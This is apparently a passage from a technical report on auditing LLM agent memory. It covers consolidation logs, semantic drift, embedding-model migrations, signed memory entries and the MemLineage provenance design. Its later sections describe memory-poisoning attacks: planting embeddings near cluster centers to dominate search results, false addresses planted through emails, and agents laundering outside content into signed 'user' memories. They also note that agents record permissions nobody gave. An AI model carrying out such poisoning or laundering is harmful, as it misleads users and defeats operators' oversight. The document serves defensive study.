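In these experiments, the same experiences produced very different memories depending on how the software consolidated them. None of the experiments tested logging, but this result supports an argument for it. An auditor can't work out which procedure produced a memory from the finished memory and the experiences behind it alone, so whoever runs the software has to record the procedure at the time.

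The record of each consolidation should identify the exact model used, the memory rule, and the rule's version. The rule consists of the instructions to the model, the number of experiences per update, how the software groups them, any limit on the size of the memory, and whether the model may rewrite or delete existing lessons. The record should also include the new experiences and earlier lessons that the model saw, since the experiments suggest that both influence what it writes. If the software selects earlier lessons by a similarity threshold, the record should also name the embedding model.

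Suppose the pharmacy's insulin does spend a night in a van, and the auditor finds that the refrigeration condition disappeared on 15 April. The auditor can repair that lesson from its old text. But if the operator had switched to a cheaper consolidating model on 10 April, other lessons may have lost their conditions too. If every entry records its rule version, the auditor can list all the entries made under the new setting and check them, including lessons that haven't caused trouble yet.

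Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, describe a system that already keeps much of this record. It turns a robot's log of events into facts, such as how much force to use when picking up a glass cup. After each pass, the software logs the rule version, the first and last events it processed and the number of facts it touched. Each fact is also stored with its rule version and a pointer to the last event that supported it. Because the rule only groups and counts, the same events under the same version always give the same facts. In a test with 1,000 simulated grasps, shuffling their order made no difference, whereas GPT-5.4's lessons changed considerably depending on how the same puzzles were divided into updates.

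A rule that only counts could not have written the delivery lesson, because that requires understanding text. Qin and colleagues sketch a version that uses a language model but did not build it. In that version, they would also record the model's identity, the version of its instructions and its decoding parameters (the settings that control how it picks each word), and a person would approve each new fact before the robot could use it. A second run might still produce different text, so the log also has to keep the model's original output. Qin and colleagues used only synthetic data in their tests and assumed that nobody had tampered with the event log.

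In the puzzle experiments, the researchers kept a similar record for their own analysis. They saved a copy of the memory after every consolidation and required the model to mark each entry as kept, new or merged and to list the entries and puzzles it came from. This let them follow one lesson about frames through its rewrites. An early version included an instruction to mirror the objects inside the frame. A later version omitted that instruction and added one about recoloring the objects, and the last version replaced recoloring with moving them. Each version looks complete by itself, so a reader can see the losses only by comparing versions. However, the model reported its own sources, and nobody checked whether it had used other entries without listing them.

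### Keeping the original episodes

An old version of a lesson can restore lost wording, but checking whether that wording was right, or rebuilding the lesson under a better rule, requires the original episodes. These are the records of what happened in each task. The delivery lesson came from a record of four missed deliveries, including the insulin. If the software deleted that record after creating the lesson, nothing in memory after 15 April would show why refrigeration mattered.

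Raw histories grow without limit, though, and the researchers concede that accumulating episodes can't be the long-term answer on its own. A partial solution is to keep the episodes in an archive that only auditors and repair tools open, which takes up storage but no space in the model's input. Writing lessons to a separate store, an option that comes up again with Anthropic's hosted memory, also keeps consolidation from overwriting the original episodes.

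The agent may not need many episodes either. In four repeats of an ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of chores without memory and 91% with all the available logs of earlier chores in its input. It completed 89% with 64 logs and 77% with 16. With the best of three consolidation methods in the same test, it completed 75%. The logs were also summaries, but each covered one episode and the software never merged them. Consolidation sometimes did better in other tests. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with consolidated lessons and at most 70% with logs. An operator can therefore limit what the agent reads by choosing or deleting whole episodes, but should test whether lessons would work better for the agent's task.

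Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, address semantic drift, the gradual change of meaning through repeated summarizing. In their example, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests wings made with one of the world's hottest peppers. They propose keeping an append-only log of the original episodes alongside a memory that the agent can change, and periodically correcting the memory against the log.

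They measure drift with embeddings. If *E*(*M*) is the embedding of the memory after *T* updates and *E*(*K*) is the embedding of what the memory ought to contain, the drift is

δ = 1 − cos(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

If each update adds at most ε of drift, the total after *T* updates is at most *T*ε. Reconciling after every *N* updates limits it to about *N*ε, plus any error the reconciliation leaves. With ε = 0.01, drift could reach 0.5 after 50 updates, but only 0.1 with reconciliation after every tenth update.

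This result assumes that reconciliation always brings the memory back to within a fixed error, which is hard to achieve, especially if another language model does the reconciling. The measure is also rough. An embedding model may well place "mild spicy food" and "very spicy food" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, even though the difference matters to the person eating. Lam and colleagues present their proposal as a conceptual framework and leave its predictions for others to test.

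Reconciliation also can't correct an error in the log itself. If a planted document gave the agent a false address, the log will contain that document, and rebuilding the memory from the log will restore the false address. The archive also holds more personal data than the lessons do, which worsens the conflict between append-only histories and requests to forget.

### Summaries that lose their sources

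Consolidation can damage the record of where a claim came from even when it leaves the claim itself intact. Ding and colleagues observe that provenance is usually lost first, because a summary turns many episodes with known sources into one text with none. A claim then looks better supported than it is, a failure they call corroboration laundering.

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's agent on 5 May that the Hill Street branch closes at noon on Saturdays, and the memory service stores this. The agent repeats it to a second customer on 9 May and a third on 12 May. Both thank the agent, and the service extracts the closing time from their conversations too. At the end of the month, the consolidating model finds three matching entries and writes, "Several customers have confirmed that Hill Street closes at noon on Saturdays." Only the first customer made this claim, and she may have been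 thinking of a holiday weekend.

As with Anna Keller's false address, an auditor could not find the mistake from links to conversations alone, because they lead to three different customers. If the record also shows that the agent retrieved the 5 May entry before answering the other two customers, the auditor can trace all three entries to one remark and count one source instead of three.

Ding and colleagues would therefore let consolidation shorten a text only if enough of its provenance survives for someone to verify, attribute and later revise it. In the Hill Street case, the summary would have to keep its links to the three entries, and the two later entries would have to keep their links to the first. If the first customer then writes that she was mistaken, the software can find the summary and both later entries, and the pharmacy knows which two customers to contact.

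## Replacing the embedding model behind stored memories

If an operator switches to a new embedding model but keeps the old model's embeddings, searches of the memory store start to return the wrong entries, because embeddings from different spaces aren't comparable. An agent can therefore lose access to a memory even though nobody has edited, merged or deleted it.

### A wrong answer without an error

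Suppose the pharmacy's embedding model outputs only two numbers. The store holds (1, 0) for the entry about the penicillin allergy and (0, 1) for an entry about the customer's preference for morning phone calls. When the customer asks, "Which medicines am I allergic to?", the old model turns the question into (0.95, 0.31). All these vectors have a length of about 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 0.95 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.95 for the allergy and 0.95 × 0 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.31 for the phone calls.

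The new model captures meaning just as well, but its space is rotated 90 degrees, so every (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The same question's embedding is now (−0.31, 0.95).

| Question embedded by | Entries embedded by | Similarity to allergy | Similarity to morning calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| New model | Old model | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| New model | New model | 0.95 | 0.31 |

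In the second row, the software returns the entry about phone calls with the same high score the allergy entry used to get. It reports no error, because it can multiply and sort pairs of numbers whichever model they came from. In the third row, after the operator re-embeds the entries, the scores are as good as before.

Unlike in the example, a mismatched search tends to give every entry a low score instead of giving the wrong entry a high one. This is because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√3072 ≈ 0.02 for 3,072 dimensions. But software that always returns the top three entries will still return three, so nobody notices the low scores unless the software logs them.

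### Two Google models of the same length

Google made gemini-embedding-001 generally available in July 2025 (Choi, 2025, *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*) and followed it with gemini-embedding-2 on 22 April 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Embedding 2*). According to Google's *Embeddings*, the two models' embedding spaces are incompatible, so anyone who upgrades must re-embed all existing data. A program that checks only the length of an embedding will accept either model's output, because both produce 3,072 numbers by default.

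The models also take input in different formats. With the older one, a developer sets a parameter to mark a text as a question or a document to be found. The newer one has no such parameter, so the developer writes the task into the text. The customer's question becomes "task: search result | query: Which medicines am I allergic to?", and the entry becomes "title: none | text: The customer is allergic to penicillin."

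These added words change the embedding. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes a list of numbers for each token of the input, averages these lists and converts the average to the final size. In training, the input included the task description as well as the question, so the average included the tokens of both. The team left the description out at random to make the model less dependent on it, but Google still tells developers to use a consistent task format. Two programs that call the same model with different formats may therefore produce embeddings that don't match well.

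Shortened embeddings also cause problems. To save storage, developers can keep only the first 768 or 1,536 numbers of an embedding. The newer model rescales the shortened list to length 1, but with the older one developers have to do this themselves. Suppose a question is (0.8, 0.6) and one entry, (0.48, 0.36), was not rescaled. That entry points in the same direction as the question but has length 0.6. Another entry, (0.96, 0.28), points in a slightly different direction and has length 1. The first entry ranks higher by cosine similarity (1 against 0.94), but the second is closer by straight-line distance (0.36 against 0.40), which is the measure Memory Bank uses.

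The number of embeddings can also differ. If a program sends ten entries in one list, the older model returns ten embeddings, but the newer model may return a single embedding for all ten unless the program wraps each entry separately.

A model's name is not enough to identify an embedding space, and a change of name doesn't always mean a new space. Since 6 November 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of vendors' announcements. The two share one space, so developers don't need to re-embed anything. Google also redirects requests between different text-generating models. From 1 December 2026, a request for gemini-2.5-flash will go to gemini-3.5-flash-lite, so a log that records only the name in the request would identify the wrong model.

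Operators can't always postpone a replacement. Google shut down text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed no retirement date for a later model, gemini-embedding-001. After a shutdown, the operator still has the stored embeddings but can't search them in the usual way, because it can no longer embed new questions in the same space.

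### Different results even after a correct replacement

Even a complete and correct replacement changes what an agent finds. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of embedding models on a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web texts and search questions. For each question, they took the new model's top ten passages and counted how many were missing from the old model's top fifty. Between bge-small and bge-base, two sizes of one model family, 14.0% were missing. Across all ten main text pairs, the share ranged from 11.3% to 29.2%, and the lowest value came from two models of different families. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model will find the same entries as the old one, even if both come from the same family. If an auditor repeats a search after the replacement, the results may differ from what the agent originally found.

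Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested two versions of one embedding model, bge-large-en 1.0 and 1.5, which both produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so the language models couldn't know them from training. The agents answered 42.6% of the questions correctly when all passages had old embeddings, 54.5% when all had new ones, and 47.5% when half had old and half had new.

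The half-finished upgrade raised accuracy by five points, whereas a complete one would have raised it by twelve. An operator who only compared accuracy before and after would probably have been satisfied, unaware of the larger possible gain. Average accuracy also doesn't show which memories are affected, and Goyal and Ray attribute the loss to experiences stored as old vectors. The loss might be greater with two unrelated models, since successive versions of one model may well have similar embedding spaces, but the experiment covers only this pair.

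### Warnings from makers of memory software

At least one maker of agent memory software documents this failure in its own product. Honcho checks the number of dimensions at every startup and won't run if it is wrong. It doesn't check the model, because the database doesn't record which model produced an embedding. According to Honcho's *Changing Embeddings*, switching to another model with the same number of dimensions "will silently succeed". New entries get embeddings from the new model, old entries keep theirs, and searches get worse without any warning. Honcho tells operators to set up a new installation, load the original data into it and then redirect their users.

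A user of MemOS, another memory system, reported the same gap on GitHub. The user, z6166, wrote that its database stores each embedding's number of dimensions but not the model that produced it, so existing memories stop working with vector search after a switch to a new model. Neo4j's guide for its agent memory, *Migrate to a new embedding model*, tells operators to recompute the embeddings even when the dimensions match. According to the guide, they need the original text and the old model's identifier and settings, and they should pause writing and searching until they have checked the result.

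These are warnings and a user's report, and none describes an incident with a count of lost memories, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. A low number of reported incidents would not be very reassuring, because users see only that an agent has forgotten something, which happens for many other reasons.

### When a threshold changes its meaning

Many memory systems, including Memory Bank, search for similar entries before storing a new one, which AWS recommends to avoid duplicates. They then need a similarity threshold, such as 0.90, above which they merge two entries.

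That number depends on the embedding model. The table gives invented scores for the entry "The customer is allergic to penicillin" and two other entries, under an old model and two possible replacements.

| Compared with | Old model | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer has a penicillin allergy." | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| "The customer's son is allergic to penicillin." | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

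Under the old model, the rule merges the two descriptions of the customer's allergy and keeps the son's separate. With replacement A, the rule merges the son's allergy as well, and the pharmacy may lose track of which of them is allergic, or that both are. With replacement B, the rule merges nothing, so duplicates accumulate. Three descriptions of the same allergy can then fill all three search results, leaving no room for an entry about a dangerous drug interaction.

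Both replacements rank the pairs correctly, and either would work with a suitable threshold, such as 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B. Replacing the model changes what the memory rule does, even though the operator hasn't edited the rule. A log of rule versions would contain the same "above 0.90" before and after the replacement, so an auditor who used it to list the entries made under the changed rule would find none. Returning to the old model doesn't separate the entries that were already merged.

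One developer reported a shift of this kind in the GitHub discussion *Different similarity results when using text-embedding-3-small or text-embedding-3-large models*. The developer searched the Italian Wikipedia page on the town of Taggia for its population. The same question and document scored lower with both of OpenAI's two newer models than with the older text-embedding-ada-002. A program that ignores results below a fixed score could therefore return nothing after such an upgrade, even though the right passage still ranks first.

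### Three ways to migrate

The simplest method is a full rebuild. The software embeds every stored text with the new model and builds a second search index, while searches continue to use the old model and index. Once the operator has tested the completed second index, all searches switch to it at once.

An adapter avoids or postpones this work by converting the embeddings of questions instead of those of stored entries. The new model embeds the question, the adapter converts that embedding into the old space, and the software searches the old index. In the two-number example, the adapter only has to rotate the question's embedding back by 90 degrees, which changes (−0.31, 0.95) into (0.95, 0.31) and restores the correct search result.

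Real spaces don't differ by such a neat rotation, so the developer has to estimate the adapter from texts that both models have embedded. If *b*ⱼ is the new embedding of text *j* and *a*ⱼ the old one, the simplest kind of adapter is the rotation *R* (reflections are allowed too) that minimizes

Σⱼ |*R* *b*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ|²

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested this method along with a more flexible linear map and a small neural network. With 20,000 pairs from a database of a million texts, the adapters reached 95 to 99% of the new model's Recall@10 and added less than ten microseconds per search. When the starting model was much older and simpler, the best result was 71.5%.

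The third method, window re-ranking, uses the old index only to find candidates. The old model finds, say, the fifty entries closest to a question. The software embeds those fifty with the new model, unless it has already done so, and ranks them by their new embeddings. Meanwhile, a background process re-embeds the rest of the store.

Zhao and colleagues tested all three methods. They point out that every method must eventually embed every text if the operator wants to retire the old index. The methods differ in when they do that work and in how good the results are until it is finished. The table shows the results for an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base. Recall@10 counts passages that people had judged relevant.

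| What answers questions during the migration | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Old model with old index (full rebuild under way) | 0.8335 |
| Rotation adapter | 0.4119 |
| Best of five kinds of adapter | about 0.56 |
| Re-ranking of fifty candidates | 0.878 |
| New model, after the migration | 0.8805 |

Re-ranking came very close to the new model, but it had embedded 26.4% of the passages by the time it had answered all the test questions, compared with 3% for the rebuild's background process. It also slows searches. Embedding fifty passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics card, plus a wait if the card was busy with the background work.

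### Why 95% can be worse than the old model

Vejendla reports that adapters reach 95 to 99% of the new model's recall, while Zhao and colleagues got at most 64% for the change from MiniLM to bge-base. Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things on different data.

Vejendla counted a search as correct if it returned the ten texts that the new model places closest to the question. The new model therefore scores 100% by definition, and the adapter's percentage measures how closely its results match the new model's. Zhao and colleagues instead checked whether the search returned the passage that answers the question, and they compared the adapter with both the old and new models.

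The second comparison matters more when deciding whether to use an adapter, because the operator can keep running the old model. In the MiniLM example, the old model already achieves 0.8335 / 0.8805 = 94.7% of the new model's recall, so an adapter has to exceed that to be worth installing. This threshold rises as the improvement from the upgrade shrinks, and for bge-small to bge-base it is 98.3%. On a collection of program code, the best adapter reached 99% of the new model's recall, well within Vejendla's range, but the old model reached 99.9%.

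Adapters beat the old model in only one of fifteen upgrades, which was between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a model family built on language models. The gain was at most 0.0044, below the 0.005 threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a real difference.

Vejendla doesn't report how well the old model did with its own embeddings of the questions. The baseline without an adapter searches the old index with questions embedded by the new model, which is the mistake from the two-number example, not the state before the upgrade. On text, it reached 59 to 72% of the new model's recall, which is surprisingly high for two unaligned embedding spaces. The old model outputs 384 numbers and the new one 768, and Vejendla doesn't explain how the software compared vectors of different lengths.

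The test questions also differed. Vejendla used whole documents from the same datasets as the stored texts, while Zhao and colleagues used short search questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, observe that questions tend to lie in a different region of an embedding space from stored texts, so an adapter trained on documents may well work better for documents than for questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also trained adapters on questions and reported whichever version did best.

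Once the old model has been shut down, the operator can no longer run the old system, so even a mediocre adapter may be better than no vector search during a rebuild. An operator who kept the original texts and their full old embeddings should be able to train the adapter with only the new model. Vejendla warns that training requires access to the old model, but the adapter learns from texts whose old embeddings are already in the database.

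### Small memories and large ones

A full rebuild is usually the obvious choice for a single agent's memory. Vejendla's estimates of the computing time vary. One table gives about 100 hours on a graphics card to re-embed and index a million texts, and another gives half an hour to an hour for the embedding. At the second rate, 10,000 memories would take around half a minute. Goyal and Ray paid about 1.3 cents to re-embed each of their test histories, and this restored performance in all 96 cases. The operator of such a small store can follow Neo4j's advice and pause it during the rebuild, so that no search runs on a half-converted memory.

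Re-ranking offers little in a small store, because a few hundred questions will touch nearly every entry. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each question nominates *K* candidates from *N* entries, the expected share of entries embedded after *m* randomly drawn questions is at most

1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*m*

With a million passages, 6,980 questions and fifty candidates per question, the limit on the share of passages retrieved is 29.5%. The actual share was 25 to 27% because popular passages came up repeatedly. In a memory of 2,000 entries with 25 candidates per question, the limit reaches 98% after 300 questions. In the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, less than 4% were retrieved for the same 6,980 questions, so an operator could put off re-embedding most of the collection.

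How much an auditor has to reconstruct also depends on the method. After a full rebuild with a clean switch, the auditor can identify the embedding space a search used from the time of the search alone. With an adapter, the result also depends on the adapter's version. In one of Vejendla's experiments, the software retrained the adapter every hour to keep up with a gradually changing database, which would mean 24 versions a day. With re-ranking, the software uses the old space to select candidate entries and the new space to order them. It also searches a small new index of entries that it has already converted or newly written, so the result can depend on how much it had converted by the time of the search.

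### What to record

The following records would let an auditor separate a change of embedding space from a change to the memories themselves.

| Record | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| A space identifier on every embedding | Whether two embeddings are comparable |
| A hash of the exact text that the model embedded | Whether the embedding belongs to the entry's current text |
| Start and end of each migration | Which searches may have run on a half-converted memory |
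| The space and any adapter used for each search | Which entries the agent could have found at that time |
| Results of fixed test questions before and after | Whether the change hid important entries |

The space identifier has to cover everything that defines the embedding space. Zhao and colleagues fixed the model's revision, the text placed before each input, and technical settings such as how the model combines tokens. The operator can store the full list once and attach a short hash of it to every embedding. An Internet-Draft, covered in a later section, includes a descriptor of this kind.

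The hash stored with each embedding must cover the exact text the model received, including any added words such as "title: none". If a pharmacist adds sulfa drugs to an allergy entry and the software fails to compute a new embedding, the hash of the current text won't match the stored one. If the outdated embedding went unnoticed, searches about sulfa drugs would miss the entry even though its text lists them.

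Suppose another customer with a penicillin allergy asks for amoxicillin on 14 October, and the agent places the order. Nobody has ever edited the allergy entry, so a log of text changes doesn't explain the mistake. The migration log shows that the pharmacy was converting its memory from 13 to 15 October. The search used the new embedding space while the allergy entry still had its old embedding, so the search missed it. The auditor can then list every other search that ran on those three days, including those for customers who haven't complained. Without these records, the auditor would test the search on 20 October, find the allergy entry ranked first and probably blame the language model for ignoring it.

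Fixed test questions can catch the problem before a customer notices it. The pharmacy writes questions for which it knows the right entry, such as the one about the dentist's amoxicillin, and saves the entries returned, their order and their scores. It repeats the test after the migration, before the agent is put back into service. It should also keep a few pairs of entries that the software should merge and a few that it should leave separate, to check whether the threshold still works.

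Goyal and Ray recommend a small test right after an upgrade to expose immediate failures, and a broader one for a reliable assessment. If a migration breaks 5% of searches, a test of twenty independent questions has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the problem. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that 250 questions were enough to decide whether an upgrade was worthwhile when the two models differed by at least two points of recall, but smaller differences could require thousands.

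The operator should also run the test on the real memory store. Zhao and colleagues tested samples of 1 to 25% of their passages, and 100 of the 108 samples understated the difference between the models, because a smaller collection contains fewer similar passages that a search could return by mistake.

### Checking embeddings by computing them again

An attacker can also change an embedding while leaving its text alone. Li and colleagues found that planted embeddings amounting to about 1% of a database took up roughly 80% of the places in the top ten results. They divided the stored embeddings into groups and put planted ones, attached to harmful texts, near the center of each. The attacker didn't need to know what users would ask. The area around a group's center is usually almost empty, and a point placed there is closer to many questions than the real entries are.

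If an attacker stores a text with an embedding that the model didn't produce from it, a hash of the text won't reveal the attack, because the text hasn't changed since it was stored. An auditor can look for such mismatches by taking a random sample of entries, checking each text against its hash, embedding it again under the recorded settings and comparing the result with the stored embedding. The cosine similarity should be almost exactly 1. Rounding on different hardware can cause small differences, so the auditor should first embed some texts twice to see how large these normally are.

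The pattern of mismatches helps identify the cause. If nearly all entries fail, the recorded settings are probably wrong. If only entries written before a certain date fail, the operator may have changed models without converting the old entries. In the two-number example, the stored allergy embedding is (1, 0) and the recomputed one is (0, 1), which gives a similarity of 0. A few scattered failures are more suspicious, although they can also occur when an entry is edited and the software doesn't compute a new embedding. The auditor can check for this by comparing the hashes.

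The size of the sample determines what the auditor can expect to find. If a share *p* of the embeddings is false, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the embeddings are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, the chance is only 26%, and an attacker who wants to hide one customer's allergy needs to change just one embedding. In a store of a few thousand entries, the auditor may as well check every embedding.

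Some attacks pass this check. An attacker can word a text so that the genuine embedding model gives it an embedding close to those of the targeted questions, and the recomputed embedding will then match the stored one. A false memory planted through a document, as in the sleeper attacks, also has a correct embedding.

The check also depends on access to the old model. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a user on Google's developer forum reported that calls to both models failed. Operators can't recompute embeddings once the model that made them is unavailable. An operator who hears of a planned shutdown should run the check while the model still works and keep the results with the migration record. A signed hash of each embedding, made when the software first stores it, would let an auditor detect later changes without the model, but it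 couldn't show that the embedding matched its text to begin with.

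## MemLineage: signed entries, a tamper-evident log and recorded ancestry

A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since its writer signed it, but not what the writer based it on. *MemLineage*, which Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in May 2026, combines signatures and a tamper-evident log with a record of each entry's ancestry. The software uses all three to block sensitive actions, such as payments, when the memory behind them can be traced to an untrusted source. It is a research prototype, written as an add-on for LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

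### What an entry contains

| Field | Content | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number | Which entry a link or tombstone refers to |
| Text | The memory itself | What the agent could read |
| Writer | The user, an agent, a tool or an outside source | Which public key belongs to the signature |
| Source hash | Hash of the original document or message | Whether a copy of that document is the right one |
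| Context hash | Hash of the model's input at the time of writing | Whether an archived copy of that input is the right one |
| Trust level | A number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) | How the software classified the entry |
| Parents and weights | Earlier entries behind this one, each with an estimate of its influence | The entry's ancestry |
| Time and random number | Time in nanoseconds and 16 random bytes | When the writer created the entry, and whether it is a duplicate |
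| Signature | Computed from all the other fields | Whether any of them has changed |

The source and context hashes help only if someone keeps the originals. In Anna Keller's case, the source hash could confirm that an email in the archive is the one the assistant read on 4 May, but nobody could recover a deleted email from its hash.

The entry has no field for the model that wrote it, the version of the consolidation rule or the embedding space. When the delivery lesson lost its condition about refrigeration, an auditor could follow the entry's parents back to the earlier lesson, but could not learn from them that the operator had switched to a cheaper consolidating model a few days before. The context hash covers the instructions if they were part of the model's input, but an auditor can use it only to check a guess about what they were.

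### A Merkle tree over four entries

The log is a Merkle tree. Suppose the pharmacy's store holds four signed entries about a customer. The software hashes each entry's identifier together with its signature to make a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs and hashes the two results together to produce the root.

Real hashes are far too long to work through by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a simple stand-in for the hash function:

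*H*(left, right) = the last two digits of 7 × left + 3 × right

| Entry | Leaf | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 14 | 54 | 64 |
| Morning phone calls | 52 | | |
| Delivery address | 83 | 62 | |
| Stomach upset from clarithromycin | 27 | | |

The first pair gives 7 × 14 + 3 × 52 = 254, so its hash is 54. The second gives 662, so its hash is 62. Combining the two hashes gives 7 × 54 + 3 × 62 = 564, so the root is 64.

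Now an employee who can use the agent's signing key changes the delivery address and signs the entry again. The new signature changes the leaf from 83 to, say, 31, which changes the hash of the second pair to 98 and the root from 64 to 72. An auditor who wrote down the old root last week can tell that someone has altered the history.

Without the key, the employee could change only the text. The leaf and the root would stay the same, because the leaf is computed from the signature, not the text. But the signature would no longer match the entry. The auditor therefore has to check both the signature and the log.

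An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For the original address entry, the software supplies two hashes, 27 and 54. The auditor computes the leaf, 83, from the entry, combines it with 27 to get 62, and combines 54 with 62 to get 64, which matches the root. A log with a million entries needs about twenty hashes per proof, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents' actions, a proof for 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes.

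To delete an entry, MemLineage adds a tombstone to the log with the entry's identifier and the reason, and keeps the old leaf. This prevents anyone from removing an entry without leaving a record. The leaf is only a hash, so it can stay even if the operator erases the text.

### When an agent signs someone else's claim

Signatures stop attackers who insert entries directly into the store. In tests reported in *SMSR* (2026), such attacks succeeded in 93 to 100% of attempts without a defense and in none when the software required a valid signature.

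But an attacker can get an agent to write and sign the entry itself. If the area manager's assistant had signed "Contract drafts for Anna go to her outside account," the signature would have been genuine, but the entry wouldn't have mentioned the planted email. Security researchers call it laundering when rewriting keeps a claim but removes its untrusted origin. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording of a retrieved memory can't recover an origin that an earlier step discarded.

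In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their example, a web page contains advice to resume a certain workflow when setting up a monitor, and the model stores this as the user's own workflow. They tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on attack cases based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents that handle banking, travel and office tasks. In 95.8 to 100% of these cases, the resulting memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something already confirmed. However, the models were small and their instructions asked for helpful memories without mentioning sources, so a newer model with better instructions might do this less often.

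False permissions can also appear in memory without an attack. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) refers to experiments in which models recorded permissions that nobody had given, even in ordinary runs.

### Links that pass on distrust

MemLineage deals with laundering by linking each new entry to its parents. It treats the entries that the agent retrieved just before writing as possible parents and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. The simplest method gives every link a weight of 1. In a second method, another language model, the judge, estimates how much each entry influenced the new text. A third method uses the writing model's internal attention values, so it requires a model whose internals can be inspected. The paper lists this third method among those it evaluates but gives no results for it.

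Trust levels run from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for external ones, with 1 and 2 for entries derived from trusted and untrusted sources. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the link from parent *p* to new entry *c*, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses, the rule is

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among all parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Higher levels mean less trust, so one strong link to an untrusted parent makes an entry untrusted, however many trusted parents it has. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.30 and an entry draws on a message from the user (level 0, weight 0.8) and an outside email (level 3, weight 0.5). The entry gets level 3. If the judge had given the email a weight of 0.2, the software would have ignored that link and given the entry level 0. An entry with no link above the threshold also counts as trusted.

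Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of any chain in which every link's weight is above the threshold. The proof goes link by link and assumes that the weights are right. To test the effect of falling weights, they give the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiply the weight by 0.7 for each further link. The table applies these weights to a chain that starts with an outside email, which an agent summarizes before summarizing each summary in turn.

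| Summary | Weight of the link to the previous text | Above 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | Yes |
| Second | 0.630 | Yes |
| Third | 0.441 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.309 | Yes, just |
| Fifth | 0.216 | No |

The fifth summary counts as trusted, although everything in it may come from the email. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because the software then ignores more links.

The researchers tried seven thresholds on chains of one, two, three and five links. They recommend at most 0.30 for chains of up to three links and about 0.10 for chains of up to five. These are the highest values they tried that worked, but with these weights, any threshold below 0.441 would work for three links and any below 0.216 for five. The paper is inconsistent about these limits. In one passage, the researchers require a threshold *below* 0.10 for five links, but 0.10 itself works in their results table.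 In the introduction, they also claim that a test with a single link would suggest 0.30 as the limit, although 0.50 worked in that test too.

The falling weights are an assumption and came from a script, not a real judge. Each weight describes only one rewriting, so a fifth summary may follow the fourth as closely as the first followed the email. Real weights are more likely to go up and down, and a single low one anywhere in the chain is enough to lose the recorded link back to the email.

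An operator can also change the threshold without touching any entry. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.30 would turn some distrusted memories into trusted ones the next time the software computed their levels. The entry stores the weights but not the threshold, so a log of settings has to record the threshold separately. With the stored weights and that log, an auditor can recompute an entry's level under either the old or the new threshold.

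### Blocking an action

When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the entry's signature and inclusion proof and wraps the text in a tag that gives its trust level. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, paying a bill, running code or writing a file, a component called the gate reads these tags rather than asking the model which memories it used. If a detail of the action comes from an entry with untrusted ancestry, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, replace the detail with one from a trusted source, or remove the entry and let the agent try again.

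In Anna's case, the assistant tries to send the contract draft to the false address on 18 May. The gate finds that address in an entry whose parent is an email from outside the company. If the operator has named the staff directory as a source for addresses, the gate inserts Anna's real address and records both the source it rejected and the one it used. If no trusted source is available, it blocks the email.

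Untrusted entries stay available for everything else. The assistant could still have told another colleague the false address on 9 June, because answering a question isn't a sensitive action. The gate also wouldn't have stopped the amoxicillin order after the August merge, because both conversations behind the merged sentence were with the customer, whom the pharmacy trusts. The auditor could at least have followed the parent links from that sentence back to the original warning.

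### Results of the tests

The main test compares three attacks and three levels of defense.

| Attack | No defense | Signatures and log only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer without a registered key plants an entry (modeled on an attack called AgentPoison) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A planted entry arrives by a normal route and gets the agent's signature (modeled on MemoryGraft) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
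| The agent summarizes outside text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

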